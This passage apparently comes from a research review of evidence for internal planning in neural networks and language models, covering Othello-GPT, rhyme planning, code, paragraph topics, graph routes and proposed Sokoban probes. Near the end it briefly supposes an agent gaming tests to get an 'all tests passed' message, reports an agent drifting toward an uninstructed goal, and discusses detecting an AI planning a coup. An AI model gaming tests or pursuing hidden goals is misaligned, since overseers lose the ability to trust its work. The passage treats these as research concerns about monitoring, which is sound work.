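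*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes the network as first updating its board and then using it to predict legal moves. That can't be all it does, because Nanda and colleagues found that from about the 30th move, halfway through the game, the network sometimes gets all the legal moves right at an earlier layer than the full board. This becomes more common as the board fills up, so the network may rely on a simpler rule, such as whether an empty square has discs all around it. Editing the tracked board still worked in these late positions, so the network seems to use both the board and the simpler rule.

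The network represents the present state of the board, which is not look-ahead. Look-ahead also could not have improved its predictions in training, because the players moved at random, so every legal move was equally likely whatever would happen next. Li and colleagues trained another copy on about 112,000 championship games, whose players presumably did think ahead, but they probed that copy for the present board too.

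The closest thing to a transition model in Othello-GPT is a set of directions that mark which discs the latest move flipped. When Nanda and colleagues subtracted the direction for one of these discs, the network mostly predicted moves as if the disc had kept its old colour. But a planner would have to represent the effects of moves not yet made, and these directions cover only the latest move.

The result still matters for language models because a network trained only to predict tokens built a representation of the board, which never appears in the text, and its outputs depend on that representation.

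### Preparing for later tokens

A language model's activations at one token often contain information about later tokens. *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) distinguishes two explanations. In *pre-caching*, the network computes something for use at a later token, even though it doesn't help with the current one. With *breadcrumbs*, the network computes only what helps with the current token, and this happens to be useful later as well.

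Pre-caching can arise because of how training assigns credit. Let ℓ<sub>j</sub> be the loss for the prediction at position *j*, and let θ<sub>i</sub> be the parameters as the network uses them at position *i*. Training adjusts the parameters according to

Σ<sub>i</sub> ∂ℓ<sub>i</sub>/∂θ<sub>i</sub> + Σ<sub>i</sub> Σ<sub>j>i</sub> ∂ℓ<sub>j</sub>/∂θ<sub>i</sub>

The first part improves each prediction by changing the computation at its own position, and the second changes the computation at earlier positions to improve later predictions. Wu and colleagues trained "myopic" networks without the second part and measured how much worse these networks performed.

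Myopic networks did far worse than ordinary ones on an artificial task designed to require pre-caching. At each position the network received a number *x*. At randomly chosen positions it had to output the sum of sin(10*x*) over the previous ten numbers, and elsewhere it only had to repeat *x*. Computing each sine as its number arrives doesn't help with the current output but makes the later sum easy. Ordinary networks learned to do this, and their error stayed below 0.1. The myopic networks had errors of about 1 or more, compared with 1.26 for always answering zero.

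With real text, the difference was small. A myopic GPT-2 had a loss of 3.40, compared with 3.28 for an ordinary one and 5.33 for one that could not use earlier positions. The myopic network kept about 94% of the benefit of context, which suggests that a small language model mostly leaves breadcrumbs. In a second family of models, with 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, pre-caching mattered more in the larger ones.

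In these experiments, the network prepares an intermediate result, which need not be a word, an action or a state. Storing a sine for later also isn't planning, since the network doesn't choose any output for the sake of a later one. A network can also plan without pre-caching. To predict "an" in "Someone who handles financial records is an accountant", it has to anticipate "accountant". Anticipating the later word helps it predict the present token, so even a myopic network could learn to do this.

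### A rhyme chosen before the line begins

The clearest case of a language model planning the text it will write comes from Claude 3.5 Haiku. Researchers at Anthropic gave it the first line of a rhyming couplet, about a man who saw a carrot and had to grab it, and the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The researchers had guessed that it wrote couplets word by word, without much forethought.

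When the researchers suppressed the features for "rabbit", the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit". The comparison that had led up to the rabbit disappeared along with the word. The researchers could also add a feature for a word that didn't rhyme. In one poem, adding "green" changed a line about a peaceful night to "Upon the meadow's verdant green". When they added "rabbit" or "green" in 25 poems, the model ended the line with the added word in 70% of cases. In the carrot couplet, the intervention had an effect only at the line break.

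Here the model represents a planned word in advance and writes towards it. Researchers can replace that word with another, which nobody has managed with a future move in Leela. However, the researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) also point out in *What's the Plan?* that the case rests on a small number of persuasive examples from a model that outsiders can't inspect.

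### Rhymes in open models

Several groups have looked for planning in models with public parameters, and they disagree about how much there is. Two of them divide planning into *forward planning*, where an early representation causes the model to produce a certain word later, and *backward planning*, where that representation also shapes the words in between so that they lead up to the later word.

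Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, require both. In their example, a model completes "The capital of Texas" with "is Austin". The model may already represent "Austin" when it reaches "Texas", and this may be why it writes "Austin" two words later. But it would probably have written "is" even without knowing the capital, so there is no backward planning.

One study tested five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. In the simplest task, the model had to choose "a" or "an" before a noun it had not yet written. The two smallest models always chose "a". The largest chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that called for it, and it used features for the coming noun to do so. Setting those features to zero caused mistakes with "an". Multiplying them by five corrected many of the models' mistakes, including those made by the models with 4 and 8 billion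 parameters. These mid-sized models also wrote phrases like "there are 1 dog", so they could work out the coming word without reliably using it to choose the one before. The models are again planning a word, but only slightly ahead.

The same models planned much less in couplets. The largest model found a rhyme about 60% of the time, mostly by improvising rather than choosing the word in advance. Near the end of the second line, it retrieved the sound at the end of the first line and then produced a word to match.

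Hanna and Ameisen could make the larger models switch to a different rhyme about 40% of the time by editing the features for sounds at the end of the first line. The edit also changed words in the middle of the second line. To test whether the new words led up to the new rhyme, they removed the last word from both the original and the altered second line and had the model finish each one, while still steering it towards the new rhyme. The model produced the rhyme about as often with the original line as with the altered one, so the altered words had not made the rhyme more likely. In a minority of couplets, though, a feature for a specific word became active a little early and seemed to set up a short phrase such as "in the night".

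Maar and colleagues reached a more positive conclusion after testing 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. To change a rhyme with "sick" into a rhyme with "pain", they averaged the activations at the end of many first lines for each rhyme, then added a multiple of the difference between the two averages at a single token. Most models then produced the new rhyme about as often as they had produced the correct one without steering.

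To test for backward planning, Maar and colleagues deleted the first line and the last word of the second, then had the model complete the remaining fragment. In all 23 models, the completion belonged to the original rhyme family more often than chance. When the second line had been written under steering, completions matched the new rhyme at a similar rate. In one example, steering changed "Soaring above where true joy will sing" into "Soaring above bathed in a golden light", and a reader who saw only "bathed in a golden" might well guess "light".

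The two groups' tests measure different things. Hanna and Ameisen kept steering the model while it finished the line, and the steering may have produced the rhyme regardless of the words before it. Maar and colleagues left only those words, so their test would detect even slight preparation for the rhyme. That preparation may span only a phrase like "bathed in a golden", which would fit the short-range planning that Hanna and Ameisen found. A model without a plan could also do better than chance if it tended to end the line whenever a rhyming word fit.

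A second task avoids the last problem. Maar and colleagues steered the models towards a different answer at the end of a question, such as "heart" instead of "eye". The models then used "a" more often and "an" less often, although they hadn't yet written the noun. This happened in all 23 models, so planning a word or two ahead doesn't seem to require a large model.

It is less clear what the steering changed in the rhyme experiments. In most models it worked well only at the last word of the first line, where the activations contain the sound of that word. The steering may have made the model continue as if the first line had ended with a different sound, and the model may not have planned the second line's rhyme.

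In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) studied rhyming couplets in models from three families, with up to 70 billion parameters. They compared the last word of the first line with the line break after it. In the largest model of each family, a probe at the line break predicted the coming rhyme word much better than probes at the tokens after it. They also patched in activations from a couplet with a different rhyme. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, patching the last word changed the rhyme, but patching the line break had almost no effect. The line break held information about the rhyme that these models didn't use.

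Only Gemma-3-27B used rhyme information at the line break. Patching the line break at layer 33 produced the other rhyme 63% of the time, though this figure comes from only five pairs of prompts and could plausibly be between 48% and 78%. Patching the last word worked in the early layers but lost most of its effect around layer 30, so the information must have moved to the line break by then. Five attention heads carried most of this information. Maar and colleagues could also steer the model at the line break, as Anthropic's researchers had done with Claude.

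Ma and Rui's result is still weaker than the one for Claude, because they changed the sound that the line had to end on, which is less specific than a word. A model could track only that the line must rhyme with "fright" and choose between "night" and "light" at the end.

### Code and ordinary prose

Couplets are unusual because the first line determines how the second must end. Code has other kinds of constraints. Nainani and colleagues applied their test for planning to Python problems that Gemma-2-2B solves correctly. They classified 13 of 60 problems as planning and 11 as improvisation, and reached no conclusion about the rest.

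In one of these problems, the model has to sort a list of pairs by their second element, which has index 1 in Python. It writes the list's name inside the sorting command and then a comma, which leaves room to specify how to sort. The "1" comes eight tokens after the comma. When the researchers suppressed features for the "1", the model wrote a closing bracket instead of the comma, and its program failed. The planned item is a token that determines what the program does when run, but the experiment tests only whether that token appears in the text.

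The base version of Gemma-2-2B, which has not been trained to follow instructions, solved all 11 improvisation problems but only 7 of the 13 planning problems. In one failure, it was preparing for two different continuations, and when the researchers suppressed the wrong one, it wrote the correct formula. Nainani and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning refines planning but does not create it. The number of problems is small, but Maar and colleagues also found more planning in instruction-tuned models than in base models.

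Hanna and Ameisen suggest why training on recorded text might produce little planning. If a model fails to predict "an", the text still supplies it, and the model then predicts "accountant". A model that learns by continuing its own outputs, as in reinforcement learning, must continue from its mistakes, so it benefits more from avoiding them.

In ordinary prose, models don't seem to represent exact words far in advance. As a control for their rhyme experiments, Ma and Rui trained probes to predict later tokens in general text. Accuracy fell steadily with distance. For tokens eight places ahead, the probes did no better at any layer than guesses based on word frequencies. In the couplets, a probe predicted the rhyme word far better, even though it also came about eight tokens after the line break on average.

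The topic of an upcoming passage is easier to recover. Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025), in *Parascopes*, took activations from Llama-3.2-3B at the break between two paragraphs and tried to reconstruct the second paragraph. One method copies the activations into the same model with an otherwise empty prompt and generates text from there. The other converts them into a summary vector, which a separate program turns into text.

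The researchers scored each reconstruction by its similarity to the original paragraph. Text written from an empty prompt scored 0.20, and a second attempt with the full context scored 0.82. The two methods scored 0.43 and 0.55, close to the 0.50 for a model that had seen the paragraph's first five tokens. The second method got at least the general subject area right in 76% of cases, but neither recovered many details. This fits Ma and Rui's result, since a paragraph's topic doesn't determine its exact words.

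In Gemma-2-9B, information about the next paragraph appears mostly at the paragraph break. Reconstructions from earlier tokens had a similarity of only 0.12 to the next paragraph, compared with 0.48 for reconstructions from the break itself. Pochinkov and colleagues take this as moderate evidence that the model attends mostly to the paragraph it is writing. They also tried to recover an outline of a whole answer from the activations at its start, but got little beyond the general subject.

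Pochinkov and colleagues count information about future text as planning if a decoder can recover it before the model writes the text. Hanna and Ameisen object that this standard is too weak, because a probe could predict the later outputs of a model that always writes 0, 2, 4, 6, although the task requires no planning. Copying activations into an empty prompt partly answers the objection, because the activations then cause the model to write about the next paragraph's topic. But in at least one of the experiments the prompt had named the topic of the second paragraph, so the model may only have retrieved it. The experiments also don't show the model adapting one paragraph to prepare for the next, which backward planning would require.

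The open models in these studies are much smaller than the leading systems of late 2026. Most measures of planning increased with model size, so the results probably understate how much planning larger models do.

### Routes through a described graph

Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, trained small transformers to find routes between numbered points described in text. The prompt lists connections between the points in random order, such as "11 8, 2 8, 1 11", and the model has to write a route from point 1 to point 2. Here the answer is "1 11 8 2". Each number in the answer is a token, a step and the place that the step leads to, so the task has the same ambiguity as Sokoban.

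Instead of training probes, the researchers compressed the activations from the prompt into one of a limited set of codes, *a*, and the activations behind each later token into another code, *b*. Then they calculated the mutual information between the two:

*I*(*A*; *B*) = Σ<sub>a,b</sub> *p*(*a*, *b*) · log [ *p*(*a*, *b*) / (*p*(*a*) · *p*(*b*)) ]

This is zero if knowing one code gives no information about the other, and it increases as the codes become more closely related.

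How far ahead the information reached depended on the task. When the models continued strings from an artificial grammar, where nearby tokens matter most, the information fell to about a fifth of its initial value within ten tokens. In the graph task, it stayed high along the whole route. On routes with two points between the start and the goal, the activations from the prompt contained more information about the second point than about the first. This could mean the model works backward from the goal, as people often do with mazes. The researchers also suggest there may be less uncertainty about the point next to the goal.

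Each graph had two correct routes and a decoy, with no intermediate points in common. When a model wrote one of the correct routes, its activations from the prompt contained 7.6 times as much information about the other correct route as about the decoy. On longer graphs, the ratio was only 1.45, and the model solved 60% of them, compared with 92% of the shorter ones. Cruz's experiments similarly found that Leela held information about the follow-ups to two first moves at once. Neither finding shows that the network compares the alternatives.

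The graph experiments are weaker evidence than the work on rhymes, because the researchers measured activations without changing them. A model that had read all the connections might represent both routes without using the later points to choose the first step. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* provides some causal evidence about a language model's choice of action, since swapping activations between nearly identical boards often changed the model's move. But this was the move the model was about to make, and the experiment does not show whether the model had represented any later moves.

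## What would planning over world outcomes look like inside a language model?

The work on chess and Sokoban suggests five features to look for in a language model that plans over outcomes. A model that plans only its text could show some version of each. A convincing test should therefore also look for a sixth, which the games could not test: the plan should depend on the outcome rather than the wording. Nobody appears to have found all six together in a language model.

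### Five features from the games

| Feature | Evidence from the games | Test in a language model | What planning text alone could produce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decodable future states | Probes read coming box pushes from the DRC and the 3rd move from Leela | Predict a later state of the task from the activations, before the model has written anything about it | Decodable later words, including words that describe the state |
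| Edits that redirect behaviour | Writing a new route into the DRC makes the agent follow it | Edit the represented state and check whether a whole series of later outputs changes to fit | A different rhyme, and a line that leads up to it |
| A transition model | The DRC's kernels encode how a push moves a box | Change what an action does and check whether the represented future changes | Knowledge of which sentences usually follow which |
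| Ranking or pruning | The DRC erases blocked routes and suppresses the weaker of two open ones | Make one represented plan unworkable and check whether the model turns to another | A choice between two words that both fit the line |
| Improvement with computation | The DRC's routes become more accurate during thinking steps | Give the model more time before it acts and check whether the decoded plan improves | A better draft |

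The closest match so far to the Sokoban experiments is a test of GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave the model text maps with one token per square and had it walk to a goal one step at a time. They then trained a small decoder to predict the model's next ten steps, all at once, from its activations just before it began to reason. The decoder got the first step right 41.5% of the time and the first five steps all right 7.3% of the time. Random guesses would get five in a row about 0.1% of the time, but that baseline is easy to beat because a route often continues in one direction for several squares.

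Even a perfect decoder would not show that the model plans over world outcomes in this case, because every step it predicts is also a word the model will write. A better target for the decoder would be something the model causes but never writes, such as the square where a box ends up.

Arghal and colleagues also tried activation patching in a preliminary experiment. They ran the model on a second map, with the agent or the goal moved, and copied activations from that run into the original one. The model's choice of step changed only when they replaced the activations in all layers at once, either at the map's tokens or at the token just before the answer. Replacing every layer at the map's tokens is close to editing the map in the prompt, and replacing every layer at the last token copies the other run's answer. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the model stores a route. In the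 DRC, by contrast, researchers marked only the start of a new route, and the network computed the rest.

For a plan about text, the transition model is almost trivial, because writing a word adds that word to the text. Predicting the word's effect on the world takes more knowledge. Suppose a model is told that the floor is ice and that boxes slide until they hit something. If it can predict the effects of its actions, it should represent the box at the far wall before it writes the command to push. But it might only have learned that sentences about sliding follow sentences about ice. Researchers would also have to show that the represented position affects which push the model chooses.

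Ranking is the hardest feature to look for. In the talk *Understanding Planning in Neural Networks*, Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who has worked on the DRC with Taufeeque, described a hypothesis that networks hold candidate plans along with evaluations of them. He was not working on language models because it "seems hard to probe for their goals". Researchers could test for ranking without first finding a score. If a model represents two routes, they could edit its represented map to block one and check whether the representation of the other becomes stronger. They could also state in the prompt that one target no longer counts, which changes the value of a route without blocking it.

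A language model may favour outcomes other than those it was instructed to pursue. Arghal and colleagues placed a key on some maps with no door to unlock. The model picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its moves away from the best route were towards the key. The researchers suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. A probe for the stated goal would miss the key's influence on the model's moves.

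More computation had a mixed effect on what the researchers could decode. After GPT-OSS-20B had reasoned, the decoder's accuracy for the first step rose from 41.5% to 66.5%, but sequences of five or more steps were easier to decode before the reasoning than after it. The accuracy of a probe for the contents of each map square fell from about 75% to 60%. The researchers think that reasoning shifts the model's activations towards its next action. The model may also have less need to store the later steps once it has written them down. Researchers could match the DRC's thinking steps more closely by having the model process filler text, such as a row of dots, which gives it more computation without letting it write a plan.

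### The same outcome in different words

In the games, each output always means the same thing. A language model can ask for the same action in many ways, and the same words can have different effects in different settings. Let *e*(*x*) be the outcome of writing *x* in one setting and *e*′(*x*) its outcome in another. A represented plan over outcomes should meet two conditions:

- **New wording, same outcome:** if the model writes *x* in one setting and *x*′ in the other, and *e*′(*x*′) = *e*(*x*), the represented plan is the same in both.
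- **Same wording, new outcome:** if the model writes *x* in both settings, but *e*′(*x*) ≠ *e*(*x*), the represented plans differ.

For several years, researchers have tested how wording affects language models' planning by renaming the parts of planning problems. *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023) gave unrelated names to the actions in Blocksworld, a puzzle about stacking blocks. GPT-3 and other models of the time solved fewer of the renamed problems, although renaming does not affect a conventional planning program.

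Newer models depend much less on familiar names. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) tested several models on 360 problems of eight kinds. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 with ordinary names and 231 when random strings replaced every name. It solved 15 of the 45 Sokoban problems with ordinary names and 14 with random ones, while the best conventional planner solved 22. GPT-5 also solved 15 Sokoban problems with ordinary names, but only 7 with random ones.

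Names chosen to make plans fail are a harder test than random names. Obadinma and Zhu (2026), in *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners*, trained a language model to invent such names for problems given to other models. The invented names cut planning success by more than 70%, even though the problems had not changed. The models still showed some understanding of the rules, but they reasoned worse and corrected fewer of their mistakes. This is good evidence that wording affects how well models plan. It doesn't show that their plans are about words, because a model that plans over outcomes would also fail if misleading names kept it from working out what its actions do.

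Activations give more direct evidence. *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (Kharlapenko, Stolfo and colleagues, 2026) studied QwQ-32B, an open model trained to reason at length, on Blocksworld puzzles with 15 sets of misleading names. In one set, "pick up" became "attack". The model solved 96% of the puzzles with ordinary names and between 5% and 47% with the misleading ones. It did worst when the new names had related meanings, such as "plant" and "harvest".

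As the model reasoned, its representations of the same action under different names grew more alike, until the similarity levelled off after about 7,000 tokens. The researchers averaged these representations over all the names and added the result to the model's activations early in its reasoning. From about layer 20 on, this raised accuracy more than adding a representation taken from the same set of names, which helped more than adding a random vector. The average gains were small, but they reached about ten percentage points for some sets. In another experiment, the researchers replaced the activations at the action names with the shared representations. The model then solved more puzzles than when they shuffled those representations among the actions.

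QwQ-32B therefore learns what "attack" does in the puzzle and represents it in a form that depends less on the word. This representation is part of a transition model, and it meets the condition for new wording. But the experiments don't show that the model represents which actions it will take later or where the blocks will end up.

Stable representations across wordings are also not enough to show planning over world outcomes. When Hanna and Ameisen had Qwen-3 models complete Spanish sentences, the models represented a planned noun such as "pulpo" with features that respond to the English word "octopus". The representation carried over between languages, but the models were only planning which noun to write. A plan for a text can concern its meaning as well as its exact words. The condition for new outcomes is therefore essential, and the experiments with renamed actions do not test it.

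### A proposed test with reversed controls

One experiment, which nobody appears to have run, would have a language model play Sokoban in text. The model would give one command at a time with no written reasoning, while a program moves the pieces and prints the new board. Sokoban suits this test because, as *SokoBench* (2026) points out, it has no simple pattern that solves ever larger levels, unlike the Tower of Hanoi. The levels should be small so that the model doesn't fail merely because it loses track of where things are.

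Each level comes in three versions. The ordinary version uses the commands "up", "down", "left" and "right". The second replaces them, in that order, with the invented words "tam", "rop", "lin" and "sek". The third uses the ordinary words but reverses the controls, so "left" moves the agent right and "up" moves it down. The prompt explains the commands in every version.

Suppose a box has to go one square right and one square down, in either order, and the agent stands diagonally above it to the left. To push the box right first, the agent steps down and then right. To push it down first, the agent steps right and then down. The researchers train a probe on the ordinary version to read the direction in which the box will next leave its square. When the model is about to push the box right, they use the probe's vectors to change the represented direction to "down", as researchers did with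 the DRC. These are the commands that each hypothesis predicts:

| Version | Without the edit | After the edit, if the plan is over outcomes | After the edit, if the plan is over words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary words | down, right | right, down | right, down |
| Invented words | rop, sek | sek, rop | No consistent change |
| Reversed controls | up, left | left, up | "Down" becomes more likely, which moves the agent up |

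The ordinary version can't distinguish between the hypotheses, but it shows whether the edit works. The version with invented words tests whether the plan stays the same when the wording changes. With reversed controls, the hypotheses predict opposite movements. If the model represents where the box will go, it should adjust its commands so that the box still goes down. If it represents the word "down", the edit should make that word more likely, even though it now moves the agent up.

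In the ordinary version, the word "down" and a downward push always occur together, so the probe might learn a mixture of the two. The researchers could instead train it on equal numbers of ordinary and reversed levels, labelled by where the box actually goes, so that "down" accompanies upward pushes as often as downward ones. A linear probe could not learn to reverse the word whenever the controls are reversed, because a weighted sum cannot express that rule. If the probe still predicted the box's route, and also worked with the invented words, it would have found something that follows the outcome.

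The model may also recognise the puzzle. Corrêa and colleagues read Gemini 3.1 Pro's reasoning and found that it often identified Sokoban from the rules alone when all the names were random. QwQ-32B also identified Blocksworld in the one set of names made of random strings, and solved it with about 2,000 tokens of reasoning instead of the usual 15,000 to 20,000. In the proposed test, a model might translate "sek" into "right", plan in familiar words and translate back at the end.

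Such a translation would not necessarily be evidence against planning over outcomes. If an internal "right" always leads to whichever command moves the box right, it effectively represents the outcome, even if it resembles the word. It would be a more serious problem if the model recalled a typical Sokoban solution without predicting its effects, as it might. An unfamiliar rule, such as boxes that slide, would make many recalled solutions fail.

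A negative result would be hard to interpret. The model might recompute the route from the printed board at each command, so that an edit has no lasting effect, or later layers might override the edited plan, as they override winning moves in Leela. If the edit failed even with ordinary words, we could conclude nothing from the other versions. A positive result would not settle whether the model predicts the box's movement or stores an instruction to push, which is also unresolved for the DRC.

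### What transfers badly

In both game networks, researchers knew where to look because each square of the board has its own place in the activations. A language model has no such layout for most subjects. Even when a prompt contains a map, the model may store its plan at a line break or spread it over several components. In Gemma-3-27B, Ma and Rui found that patching the one, two or three attention heads that drew most strongly on the rhyming word hardly changed the rhyme. Patching five together produced the new rhyme 46% of the time, so a search that tested one head at a time would have missed this effect.

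There is also no agreed list of outcomes. A probe for a box has only five possible answers, but "the customer is satisfied" could describe many states, and a model may divide up the possibilities in some other way. Jenner and colleagues had already met this problem in chess. They first planned to probe Leela for future board positions, but they didn't know what to train the probe to predict. The network might represent the most likely future board, the probability of each plausible board, or a separate board for each move it could make. A linear probe can succeed for one of these and fail for another.

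In chess, researchers also had a known best line, so they knew why a move was right. Jenner warns that with a realistic AI system there may be no example in which anyone knows for certain why it acted. The Sokoban method depends less on knowing the reason, because researchers trained its probes on what the agent went on to do. They could label a language model's later effects in the same way wherever they can record them, which is possible in a simulated office or a computer system but much harder when the effect is a change in someone's opinion.

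Part of a language model's plan may be in its written reasoning. *Why Do LLM Agents Fail in Exploring New Environments?* (2025) includes a Sokoban prompt that asks the model to copy out the current board, list its moves with their effects and draw the board it expects afterwards. A probe may then find the plan in the model's activations only because the model is rereading its own text. Editing the activations may also fail to change its answer because the original plan is still in the text. Researchers can edit the written plan directly, for example by moving a box in the predicted board, and check whether the answer changes. But a model can also write reasoning that has little effect on its choice, so they would have to test the text and the activations separately.

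The last obstacle is that a language model can represent someone else's plan. Suppose it is writing a story in which Anna wants to get a door open. It may represent the open door, keep the same representation if the story switches to French, and write different actions for Anna if someone edits that representation. It could show every feature in the table and meet both conditions on wording, even though the door exists only in the story. To distinguish this from the model's own plan, researchers would have to change the real effects of its output while keeping the story the same. For instance, if the model's words operated a real lock, a model planning for that lock should respond when someone disconnects it. In text Sokoban, the model may likewise be writing the commands of an imagined expert player. The distinction matters less for predicting the game, since the boxes move either way, than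 for predicting whether the model will pursue the same goal elsewhere.

Models trained by reinforcement learning to use tools are closer to the DRC, since their reward can depend on the results of their commands. Some researchers also train language models explicitly to predict those results. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes a model that uses the task history and the agent's latest action to predict what the environment will return, such as the output of a terminal or a web search. *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents* (2026) surveys related methods, including one that imagines sequences of actions and results and decides how far ahead to plan. These systems have a learned transition model by design, so researchers would know one thing to look for inside them. But the results still reach the model as text. An agent rewarded for repairing a program might plan to get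 the message "all tests passed" rather than a working program, and the two plans would look the same until someone made the message unreliable.

### How much can the games tell us?

One view is that we can learn little about language models from these games. Chess has exact rules and a small set of possible actions, and looking ahead is unusually valuable in it. Jenner told Filan that he suspects internal planning in a language model would look "pretty different", and that the signs of look-ahead in Leela are unusually clean because the domain is so simple. In the discussion of the original post, he added that the team's results don't show whether Leela was really trying to win or pursuing another aim that usually coincides with winning. The same methods therefore seem unlikely to identify a language model's goals.

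The mechanisms may not carry over to language models, but researchers can still learn from the methods. In the DRC, researchers read a plan, changed it and saw the network carry out the new plan, so they know what success looks like. Work on the games also exposed mistakes that would be harder to notice in a language model, such as relying on a probe whose direction has little effect on behaviour. The methods could also be useful without identifying a final goal. A commenter on Jenner's post argued that if similar work succeeded on more capable systems, researchers could see which future actions an AI was preparing for, and so whether it was planning a coup, even if it had no explicit representation of its objective. Jenner agreed that an explicit objective might matter less for safety than he had suggested, but he did not think researchers understood Leela well enough for this kind of use.

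The reply is convincing about how to test for planning, but it gives no reason to expect a particular result. It would help to study a network between the two cases, such as the transformers Jenner suggested, which learn chess from lists of moves and have to infer the board, as Othello-GPT does. Researchers could check whether such a network uses its inferred board to look ahead. It would read and write a sequence of tokens, like a language model, but researchers could still check it against exact rules and a known best line. Jenner expected this work to be harder than it was with Leela because the probe for the board would be imperfect, and he was unsure whether these networks plan at all.
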